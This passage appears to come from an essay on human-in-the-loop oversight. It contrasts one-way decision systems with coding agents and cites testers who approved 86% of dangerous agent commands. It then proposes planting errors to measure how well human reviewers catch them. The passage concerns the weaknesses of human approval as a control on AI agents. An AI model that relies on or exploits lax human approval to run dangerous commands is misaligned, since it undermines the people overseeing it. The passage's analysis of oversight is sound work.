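Wilson and colleagues would drop the loop metaphor for decision systems, because information goes in, a decision comes out and nothing returns. That description fits a system that rejects a loan application better than it fits a coding agent, whose user sees the result, corrects it and sends the agent back to work. But even a real loop doesn't guarantee control. Anthropic's testers had to approve every command before it could run, and they approved 86% of the dangerous ones. An organisation that relies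 on a human in the loop could plant errors of its own and publish how many that person stops.
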